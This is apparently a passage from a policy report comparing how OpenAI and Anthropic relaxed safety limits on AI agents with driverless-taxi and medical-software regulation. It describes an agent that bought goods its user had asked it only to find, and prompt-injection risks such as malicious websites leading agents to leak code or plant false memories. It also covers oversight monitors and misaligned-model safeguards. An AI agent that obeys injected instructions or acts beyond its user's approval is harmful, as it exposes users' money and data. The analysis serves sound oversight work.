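Comparing dots with ChatGPT agent is fair where the original danger remains. Dots browse websites that strangers control, and they can use private data and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI warns that its current defences against prompt injection do not eliminate the risk, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). It is reasonable to ask, for each limit that OpenAI introduced because of prompt injection, what now provides that protection.

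| Limit on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Equivalent in late 2026 | Published evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses on sensitive sites when the user leaves | Work continues on signed-in sites after the user closes the app. Dots have a separate check before they act. | Descriptions of the checks |
| Command line can download only images and certain datasets | Work's command line can install packages and appears to reach any website by default | As of late August, no explanation of how OpenAI protects Work against prompt injection |
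| Memory off | Dots start with ChatGPT's memory | Descriptions of the memory settings |
| Asks before purchases | Dots should ask before payments and bookings. ChatGPT Wallet also requires a security check. | Description of how Wallet works |
| Refuses account transfers | The user must take over to transfer money | Statement of the rule in help pages |

None of the entries in the last column is a test result. The most useful comparison with 2025 would be to repeat the test on which ChatGPT agent scored 67%, this time on a dot with memory on and nobody watching. OpenAI may well have run something like it before launch.

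Replacing a product can also hide the relaxing of a limit. When Microsoft raised Bing Chat's cap, anyone could compare the old number with the new one, but OpenAI did not have to announce the end of Watch Mode because the product that used it was gone. OpenAI replaces or withdraws products in this line quickly. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator, and Work then replaced ChatGPT agent. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI also withdrew Atlas after 10 months.

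### From watching the agent to leaving it signed in

Work's browser began with a stricter limit than ChatGPT agent's. Users of ChatGPT agent could take over its browser and log in to any website. Work uses a "cloud browser", which runs on OpenAI's computers. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that didn't require sign-in or payment.

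OpenAI lifted that limit on August 25, 2026, 47 days after announcing Work, when it added a sign-in form to the cloud browser, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. In the later version of the help page, OpenAI suggests signing in to a utility account to compare plans, or having ChatGPT find an appointment at a US driving-licence office and prepare the booking for approval.

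MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a second AI model first checks the sign-in request, and the site that would receive the password, for signs of deception. ChatGPT Work then pauses while the user types the password into a form that the main model can't see. After that, Work can continue even if the user closes the app or turns off their computer. Under Watch Mode, the agent would have paused on a sensitive site if the user left the conversation.

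ChatGPT agent could already stay signed in between sessions because its browser kept cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The new sign-in check protects the password, but it does not control what the agent does inside the account, as Watch Mode was meant to do.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate automated check before dots act, and Custom Rules that let users set their preferences. The check has taken over some of the work that Watch Mode gave to a person. This could be an improvement, since people approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of coding prompts. But that depends on how often the check is right about everyday tasks such as emails and bookings, and OpenAI's results for Auto-review in Codex don't show this because they concern a coding agent.

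Work also gained access to the user's own browser. By mid-October it could fill in forms, send messages and download files in open Chrome tabs, while an ordinary chat could only read the tabs, according to *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026). Until then, one protection had been that the agent worked in a cloud browser, without access to the user's own tabs, cookies and saved passwords. An agent working in the user's Chrome tabs may already be logged in to their email, their employer's systems and their bank.

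### The command line and memory

The command line has changed the most. In July 2025, it could fetch only images and a few kinds of dataset. A year later, Willison's test suggested that Work's command line could reach nearly the whole internet.

Each dot also has its own computer, which OpenAI calls a "protected workspace". A workspace can be protected from other users' workspaces and still have an open internet connection, so the phrase leaves unclear how much network access a dot's programs have. The strongest comparison for this limit is therefore between ChatGPT agent and Work.

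From the beginning, OpenAI's agent team had discussed bringing back memory. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, team member Isa Fulford said that memory was very important for agents and that a future agent should do things "without you having to even ask in the first place".

Both ideas reached business customers first. On April 22, 2026, nine months after ChatGPT agent's launch, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents for teams that keep working when their users are not. The agents had persistent memory and could request approvals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. OpenAI offered them as a research preview, and employers could control who created agents and which tools the agents used. This was more cautious than giving everyone the same abilities at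 once.

Dots brought memory and unprompted action to individual subscribers. A new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. That makes it more useful, since it can book restaurants without the user explaining their allergies each time. It also restores the source of private data that OpenAI had removed in 2025 to protect that data from prompt injection.

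Users have only partial control over this memory. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, they "currently cannot" view, edit or remove a dot's individual memories. Switching off ChatGPT's memory ends the sharing, but the dot keeps what it has already learned. A user who suspects that their dot has picked up a false or malicious "fact" from a website therefore can't find and remove it. OpenAI could have delayed memory until users could inspect it, and the word "currently" suggests that it may add the controls later.

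### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

On November 13, 2026, 45 days after it launched dots, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot complete purchases. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was first available to US subscribers to Pro, a more expensive plan than Plus, who were at least 18 and had an eligible US card.

Suppose a dot has found a pair of running shoes. The user, who has already added a card, reviews the shoes, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, only after this approval. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop sees that card's number. Constantin (2026)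 reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before purchases because OpenAI had trained it to, and training can fail. Wallet is stricter in this respect because even a confused or manipulated dot has no token to spend until the user passes the check. A similar restriction could have stopped Operator when it bought goods that its user had asked it only to find.

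The lock covers only payments that go through Wallet. Many shops store their customers' cards, so a dot signed in to such a shop might be able to place an order without a token. The user would then depend on the automated check and on the dot itself asking for approval, which OpenAI has designed dots to do before any payment or booking.

OpenAI does not intend the check on every purchase to be permanent. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the check as a distinguishing feature, but OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely. Constantin reports that users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) also describes giving agents more control as the eventual goal.

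This is more informative than "we may revisit this", because OpenAI has described what would replace the limit. A spending cap might protect some people better than asking them to approve each purchase. With a cap of $100 a month, a malicious website could take at most that amount, even from an inattentive user, while someone who approves every purchase by reflex has no limit on their losses. But people in Yan's experiment who set rules in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action, and a cap doesn't prevent a wrong purchase that falls within it.

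OpenAI sensibly started small to learn from real use, but outsiders cannot verify when it has learned enough. If OpenAI published the rate of disputed or unintended purchases, and the threshold below which it would remove the check, outsiders could judge whether Wallet was ready for delegated spending.

Transferring money remains off limits. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or moving money. In 2025, OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse account transfers, so the rule may have loosened a little if a dot can now prepare a transfer for the user to finish. The rule's strength depends on how OpenAI enforces it. If the software blocks the final step, the limit is firmer than a trained refusal that failed in 11% of tests. If the dot has to recognise that it is making a transfer, the rule could fail in the same way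 as before.

### More users and easier sign-ins

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI loosened several limits on dots. It opened them to Plus subscribers and brought them to the UK, as KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK* reports. The help page also lists the European Economic Area and Switzerland. That same day, dots became able to sign in to websites with saved passwords.

In some respects, dots rolled out more slowly than ChatGPT agent. Plus subscribers got ChatGPT agent within days of its launch but waited 64 days for dots. ChatGPT agent had also launched without the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which OpenAI was still working to include. The delay gave OpenAI two months of experience with a smaller group, though it is unclear what findings from those months would have led the company to postpone the expansion.

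The passwords can come from OpenAI's own password manager, a connected 1Password account or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user chooses the saved login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in, and the AI model does not see the password. This is safer than pasting a password into the chat, which OpenAI advises against. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, so one approval covers more than one visit.

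Users also got an Activity view, which lists what a dot is doing and has done. A separate setting can make a dot ask before it opens each new website; OpenAI does not recommend always allowing new websites instead. The Activity view helps users find mistakes, but someone who checks it weekly may not learn what a dot sent until days later. The website setting can stop a dot in time, but it gives users more prompts to read.

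OpenAI made dots available to large organisations by default, which it had not done with ChatGPT agent. In 2025, agent mode was off for Enterprise customers until the workspace owner turned it on. Dots were also off by default during a preview for administrators, but from November 18, 50 days after launch, OpenAI made them available unless the administrator opted out. Each employee still has to create a dot before it can do any work, but an administrator who overlooks the notice will end up allowing employees to create them.

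The UK launch also drew attention from the country's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. On December 2, the regulator said that OpenAI had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme for dots, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*. It had used almost the same words eight days earlier about Muse, a rival agent from Meta. KBY Technologies considers the scheme less strict than it sounds.

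### Businesses that refuse agents

Some of the firmest limits on dots come from other companies. On November 11, two days before OpenAI launched Wallet, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and that the brokerage Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are also blocking AI agents.

For customers of those companies, a block can restrict an agent more than OpenAI's own rules do. OpenAI lets a dot buy a plane ticket if the user approves the payment, but United's refusal applies even with that approval. OpenAI already requires users to make bank transfers themselves, and a bank that blocked all access by agents would also stop a dot from checking a balance.

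However, each block covers only one company's services. A dot that can't book with United can try another airline, where OpenAI's rules and the user's settings are again the main protection. Blocks also don't necessarily reflect the danger to the user. A company may turn away agents because of fraud or because it wants customers to visit its own site, and both kinds of block stop harmless purchases too. OpenAI's rules apply much more widely, so they probably affect a dot's behaviour more over a typical week.

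A business also has to recognise an agent before refusing it. OpenAI asks websites to support Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, according to Pogorelec. OpenAI wants shops to use the signatures to let its agents in, but a company could also use them to keep the agents out, much as publishers could block ChatGPT's browser in 2023 because it identified itself. An agent working in the user's own Chrome tabs may be harder to spot because its requests come from a regular customer's browser.

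OpenAI itself restricts which websites ChatGPT's agents can open. *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* (Taylor, 2026) describes a safety check that can block a site even if its owner would welcome the agents. The owner can gather evidence and ask for a review.

OpenAI cannot lift the businesses' blocks on its own. It cannot make United accept a booking, for example, whereas it can decide alone to remove the security check from Wallet, as it decided alone to launch dots with memory. It can try to persuade companies, and it has published a guide to letting its agents through firewalls. It is also working with fraud-detection firms and payment providers so that their systems stop rejecting legitimate purchases by agents.

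Many of those rejections are accidental, because shops built their defences against automated checkout before customers had agents to shop for them. Fixing these rejections will help people whose orders fail needlessly, but it will also remove an obstacle that sometimes stops a mistaken purchase. A shop that adjusts its fraud filter also has little reason to test how well a dot resists a malicious website.

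## Driverless taxis and medical software: products that need outside approval to change

Makers of driverless taxis and medical software need a regulator's approval before they loosen certain limits. This is a broader check than a company blocking AI agents, which protects only that company's own service. In California, two state agencies decide where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, may drive and whether it may charge for rides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI, and can authorise a set of later changes when it authorises the device.

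### Changes that need a new application

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it.

The DMV ties its permit to an "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the car should be able to drive properly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the conditions that applied in California in August 2026. Within a mapped area, the cars could use every type of road, including freeways, at any legal speed and at any hour. They could operate without a driver in rain and fog, but not when snow or ice was widespread. The statement sets no separate terms for airports.

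The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the current rules, which the state adopted in April 2026. A company that already has a permit must apply again before it does any of the following:

- drives on a new type of road or in a new area
- raises the car's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the speed on the permit
- changes the permitted days or hours
- drops a restriction that the permit lists
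- adds a new vehicle model
- changes the car's level of automation

The speed rule guards against permission creep. The DMV measures the increase from the speed on the permit, so a company can't avoid review by adding 10 miles per hour twice. When Microsoft raised Bing Chat's turn limit from 5 to 30 in small steps, no rule required anyone to compare each new limit with the original.

To get approval for an ordinary car, the company must complete at least 25,000 miles of autonomous testing across the intended conditions. It must also submit an updated safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. The DMV can consult outside experts, and the company may not make the change until the DMV approves it.

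New versions of the driving software are not on the list. An update can make the car drive better or worse without requiring a new application, as long as the car keeps to the same roads, speeds and hours. The list therefore covers what the car is allowed to do much more than how well it drives.

### From safety drivers to paid rides

Waymo has been allowed to test cars with a safety driver in California since 2014, and in October 2018 it received a permit to test without one, according to the California DMV. The first driverless tests covered parts of Palo Alto, Mountain View and three neighbouring towns. Waymo (2018) promised to notify new communities and ask the DMV before expanding beyond that area. The April 2026 rules require every company to test with a safety driver before testing without one, with 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles, according to the California DMV's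 *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Charging for driverless rides required the commission's approval as well. Waymo has filed four requests, which appear in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*:

| What Waymo requested | Filed | Approved | Days |
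|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

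These figures count only the commission's review. The DMV approved the fourth expansion on November 21, 2025, and Waymo waited 68 days before filing with the commission, so the process after the DMV's decision took 266 days.

### What the objectors wanted

The San José request received 23 letters of support and no formal objections, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2025). The expansions before and after it were more contentious.

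Five organisations objected to the 2024 expansion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). Los Angeles's transport department wanted more local oversight and more data about the cars. San Francisco's county transport authority wanted the commission to allow expansion only in increments. San Mateo County complained that Waymo had not consulted it enough, and the city of South San Francisco wanted the public to be able to give evidence. A taxi workers' group argued that the commission deferred too much to the DMV on vehicle safety. Another 81 organisations and individuals wrote in support.

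The commission's staff rejected all five objections as outside the scope of the review, which covered only whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the commission's existing requirements. The plan covers such things as how passengers find the right car, how they reach support during a ride and what happens if someone hostile approaches. Four of the objectors asked the commissioners to overrule the staff. The approval stayed in force while the commissioners considered the request, and they upheld it on June 20, 2024.

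In 2026, San Diego's public transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry and that local governments should have a say. A taxi committee within the agency raised similar concerns about jobs. The staff again ruled the objections out of scope, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

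But on May 1 the staff asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions, a subject close to San Diego's first complaint. They also asked how Waymo stopped children from riding alone. Waymo replied two weeks later, describing its incident teams, age requirements and in-car detection. The staff then approved the expansion as requested, without reducing the area or capping the number of cars. The standing conditions still applied, including a valid DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan.

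The commission's review took time and produced more information, but it did not reduce the 2026 expansion. It was also narrower than the objectors wanted. Staff could ask whether each expansion fitted the existing rules, but anyone who thought Waymo's growth called for different rules had to raise that in a separate rulemaking. The DMV's updated safety case is a better place to consider the combined effect of the changes, because it has to cover the whole system.

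Approval also sets an upper limit, which the company might not reach right away. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually and was preparing for San Diego first.

### Freeways

The March 2024 approval allowed paid rides on freeways, but Waymo had not decided when to expand there, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). For at least ten months, Waymo's own caution limited its freeway service more than the terms of the approval did. In 2025 it became the first US company to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

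On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, including a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to a June report cited in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Freeway rides later resumed, and in November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

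California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

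The April rules had allowed the DMV to restrict part of a permit, so Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The company therefore bears the burden of proof after a failure, and everyone knows in advance what kind of evidence would end the restriction.

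The two-agency arrangement has a weakness, however, because each approval covers only what that agency has authority to review. The commission's staff approved the latest expansion 88 days after the May incidents, on terms that included freeways. Their decision does not discuss those incidents, because they left the cars' road safety to the DMV.

### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, and paid driverless rides by Waymo on the same day. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within a week, the city's transport and planning agencies asked the commission to put both approvals on hold.

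On October 2, 53 days after the approval, a Cruise car dragged a hit-and-run victim 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on October 24. It set no end date, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to CBS News. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* explains that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The company could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect returned it to an earlier stage. The commission later put the August expansion on hold too, and still listed it as on hold in February 2026.

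The Cruise case is good evidence that a regulator can withdraw permission quickly, since the suspension came 22 days after the collision. The approval itself is less reassuring, because the commission allowed the expansion after a review of nearly eight months and despite objections from local officials. The DMV also relied partly on Cruise for the facts. The 2026 rules require companies to report more, including system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

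### How medical software can change without a new application

Makers of AI medical devices have generally needed a new FDA submission for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker ask once for permission to make several later changes. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the previous version, from December 2024, had already widened the policy from machine learning to AI in general.

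A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025):

1. The maker describes the changes it intends to make.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and introduce them.
3. It assesses their likely effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device application. If it authorises both the plan and the device, the maker can introduce the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

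A hypothetical company sells software that flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung so that a doctor looks at them sooner. In its plan, the company says it expects to retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner. It will test each new version on 2,000 X-rays not used to develop it, and will release the version only if it finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and raises no more false alarms than the old one. In its assessment of the effects, the company notes that extra false alarms could delay other urgent scans, so the plan limits them.

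The company can release the retrained version if it finds 96% of collapsed lungs and meets the limit on false alarms. If it finds 93%, the company must keep the old version or improve the new one. The plan doesn't cover software that also looks for tumours, or that gives a diagnosis without a doctor, because the company never described those changes. It also wouldn't cover releasing an untested version for the new scanners, even though the scanners are in the plan. For changes outside a plan, the maker has to check whether the ordinary rules require a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help decide this, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

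A plan resembles a staged rollout with an outside reviewer. The maker has to state the change it is working toward and the test it will use before it has the results. Neither Microsoft, with Bing Chat's turn limit, nor Anthropic, with auto mode, did this.

### How well the comparison fits general-purpose agents

Harm from a car is easier to see than harm from an AI agent. Other drivers noticed when a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol, and one of them filmed it. If an agent sends a user's private documents to a stranger, the user may never find out. A regulator of agents would therefore depend heavily on the developer's logs, and the Cruise case shows the risk of relying on a company's account, even after a very visible accident.

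A taxi's job is also much narrower than an AI agent's. Waymo can describe its permitted conditions in about two pages and test them by driving. ChatGPT Work's 223 tools make 24,753 possible pairs, and no reviewer could test all of those, plus the longer combinations and the range of tasks people might give it. But many of the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened were as simple as a ban on freeways. Codex could not use the internet, ChatGPT agent had no memory, and Claude Code asked before running a command. A regulator could list changes to limits like these without defining everything an agent does.

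Chatbots can also change more often than driverless taxi services. Waymo filed its four requests with the commission over a little more than three years, while Microsoft raised one or both of Bing Chat's caps eight times in 104 days. Reviewing every update to an agent would be unworkable, but the DMV reviews only the changes on its list. A similar list for agents could leave out new models, bug fixes and interface changes. However, such a list would miss any added risk when a more capable model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, inherits old permissions.

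### Whether review would delay useful changes

Delaying approval can cause harm. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California supported Waymo's 2026 expansion, and supporters generally argued that it would reduce crashes and make travel easier for disabled people. If they are right, the 198-day wait left some people worse off. The staff took 93 days to ask their extra questions, Waymo answered in 14, and the decision took another 91.

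The same argument applies to agents. In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. If those results carry over even partly to real work, delaying the new default by 198 days would have left many people with weaker protection. Some would have turned the prompts off while they waited. If developers needed approval to relax limits later, they might also ask for broad permissions at launch instead of starting with strict limits.

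Agreeing on a range of changes in advance addresses much of this. When OpenAI launched Codex without internet access in May 2025, it could have submitted a plan to let users switch access on for a list of approved sites. The plan could have required a test in which hostile web pages tried to steal code, and set a maximum rate of successful attacks. If Codex had passed, OpenAI could still have released the setting 18 days after launch. Turning on unrestricted access for everyone would have needed a new application. OpenAI would also have had to provide a test of online data theft, which its published evidence lacked.

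Such a plan would work less well for an agent than for the X-ray software, because an agent faces attackers who change their methods to fool it. An agent could pass a test in May and fail a new kind of attack in June. The reviewer would need to be able to update the test and suspend a permission quickly, as the DMV did with freeways. A plan also covers only changes that the developer can foresee, and agent developers often add tools and uses they would have struggled to describe a year earlier.

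Approving a plan that lists ten new tools, each with its own test, could also mean approving permission creep in advance. To prevent that, the developer would have to test each new tool with the others switched on, which would take longer than testing it alone but less time than filing a new application for every tool. Developers could still tighten a limit at any time without waiting for approval, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways outside California.

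## What company policies and laws require when a product gains a tool

AI agents have no equivalent of California's list of changes that need a new application. A developer that wants to connect its agent to the internet consults its own safety policy and, for its most capable models, laws in Europe and California. These rules grew out of concern about catastrophes such as biological attacks, and most apply when a model becomes more capable. They deal less directly with product changes that let the same model do more.

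Without changing the model, a company can add a setting that lets users connect a coding agent's offline sandbox to the internet, as OpenAI did with Codex 18 days after launch. Whether anyone has to review the change depends partly on how much harm it could do.

### Severe harm and ordinary leaks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks AI's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers catastrophes, such as the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

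The legal thresholds are lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations in Europe and California, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

The most likely harm from putting a coding agent online is much smaller than the law's $1 billion figure. A web page might trick the agent into sending a firm's source code to a stranger. If the leak cost the firm $50 million, that would be a twentieth of the legal figure. The total could be far larger if one attack worked on many users, since a million losses of $1,000 also come to $1 billion, but someone would have to decide whether those losses were a single incident.

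The main check on leaks is therefore ordinary product security review, which companies mostly keep private. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes part of it in a list of security practices for models with dangerous abilities. The list includes formal security reviews, simulated attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and a process for approving "all modifications to systems, applications, and infrastructure" before release. Read literally, the approval process covers a new network setting. But the list mainly covers protecting OpenAI's models and systems from attackers, so it is unclear whether the company applies it to what a product lets its model do.

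OpenAI also has outside auditors check its security programme, and it promises to publish a summary of the key results. Outsiders can't learn from such a summary whether anyone tested for data theft before Codex gained internet access, or whether anyone objected.

### The same model goes online

Of the company policies, OpenAI's comes closest to naming the addition of a tool. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", and one of its examples is "significant new features". However, the change must also make an earlier Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". The Capabilities Report assesses what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report explains how the company will keep a dangerous model from causing severe harm.

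If a model is well below OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the framework would probably not require a new review for making internet access available to customers. OpenAI tests for those abilities with the most capable settings and the best supporting software available, to find the most an attacker could get out of the model. The Capabilities Report may therefore already allow for tools that customers don't have, in which case adding internet access would not make it out of date. Codex was probably in this position in June 2025, when the framework was seven weeks old.

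OpenAI would, however, have to review the change before release if it rates the model High for cyberattacks and its Safeguards Report relies on the sandbox being offline. OpenAI lists "limiting internet access and other tool access" among the measures that could keep a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, from causing severe harm. Connecting the sandbox to the internet would remove that protection, so the old report would no longer apply.

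Many cases will be less clear. The Safeguards Report for a High-rated model might rely mainly on the model refusing dangerous requests and on software that monitors its use, with the sandbox as an extra precaution. Careful reviewers could then disagree about whether the report is still valid. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, but it can do so only if the team adding the setting realises that the report might no longer be valid.

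Outsiders can't easily check whether a new tool requires a fresh review, because that depends on the contents of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes information about the safeguards for its High-rated models, but may redact or summarise it. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, inherited an internet setting introduced for a less capable model. Whether that setting needed a fresh review depends on how much OpenAI was relying on the network restrictions.

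In the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Adding a tool to a released product without changing the model itself meets neither condition.

The change might instead appear in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If an earlier report described the offline sandbox as a protection, Anthropic must keep it in place or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. But a report may leave out changes made in the 30 days before publication. A change made at the start of that period could go unreported for almost seven months, and the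 product's permissions may have changed several times by then.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on permissions. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. A company could push an unchanged model over this threshold by giving it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mainly inside AI companies at first, so an ordinary customer's coding agent would fall far short of it.

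The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also focuses on capability. Google plans a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Adding a browser to an unchanged model probably wouldn't trigger an assessment, unless Google counts what the model can do with the browser as a new capability.

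### New defaults and wider audiences

Changing a default can remove a safeguard, just as adding a tool can. OpenAI lists two relevant ways to oversee an agent: a system that "forces human approval of agent actions", and a second AI that watches for harmful behaviour. If a Safeguards Report relied on human approval, replacing that approval with an automated reviewer should lead OpenAI to look at the report again. The change could still pass, since OpenAI accepts either kind of oversight in principle. To test an AI monitor, OpenAI suggests having testers play a hostile agent and checking that the monitor catches nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

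Anthropic's scaling policy does not require tests when a product gets a new default, so the tests behind auto mode's new default in Claude Code were voluntary. A company can skip voluntary tests the next time, and Anthropic published no comparable test figures when it extended the default to most of its other apps.

Under OpenAI's framework, a wider audience matters if safety depends on who the users are. For instance, OpenAI may limit a model with dangerous abilities to people whose identity it has checked. Opening that model to everyone would undermine the reason for considering it safe. Moving an ordinary feature from a $200 plan to a $20 plan would not have that effect, even though it would expose many more people to the feature's mistakes.

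### European law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it assess each of these models and send a report to the Commission's AI Office.

The code deals with tools more directly than the company policies do. It lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk that a developer should consider. It also gives access to additional tools as an example of a change that could require an updated report, if the change is material.

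OpenAI's reading of this duty has a similar effect, although it refers to uses and integrations instead of tools. OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". One of its examples is a model whose use or integration into OpenAI's systems would "materially increase risk". Connecting a model to the internet is plainly an integration, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

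OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" since the last one. The coding agent in the example still uses the same model. If OpenAI interprets "capabilities" narrowly, the check could miss a product that had gained internet access, a command line and access to the user's email in the same six months, even if nobody reviewed those changes at the time.

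The deadline for updating a report also depends on interpretation. Under the code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report must complete the assessment before offering the changed model in Europe. But a company could argue that a network setting changes only the software around the model, in which case it would have a reasonable time to update the report after recognising the need.

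OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty in advance. It already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold", and it could list connecting the sandbox to the internet as one of them. Anyone proposing that change would then know that the assessment had to be redone. This would work somewhat like the change plans for medical software, except that OpenAI would judge its own plan.

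The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The Commission imposes these penalties after something has gone wrong, and companies don't need its permission to add a tool.

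### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Adding internet access probably doesn't trigger this duty, because the model itself hasn't changed and the law doesn't mention the product around it. Someone could still argue that a model with a browser is in practice a substantially modified one.

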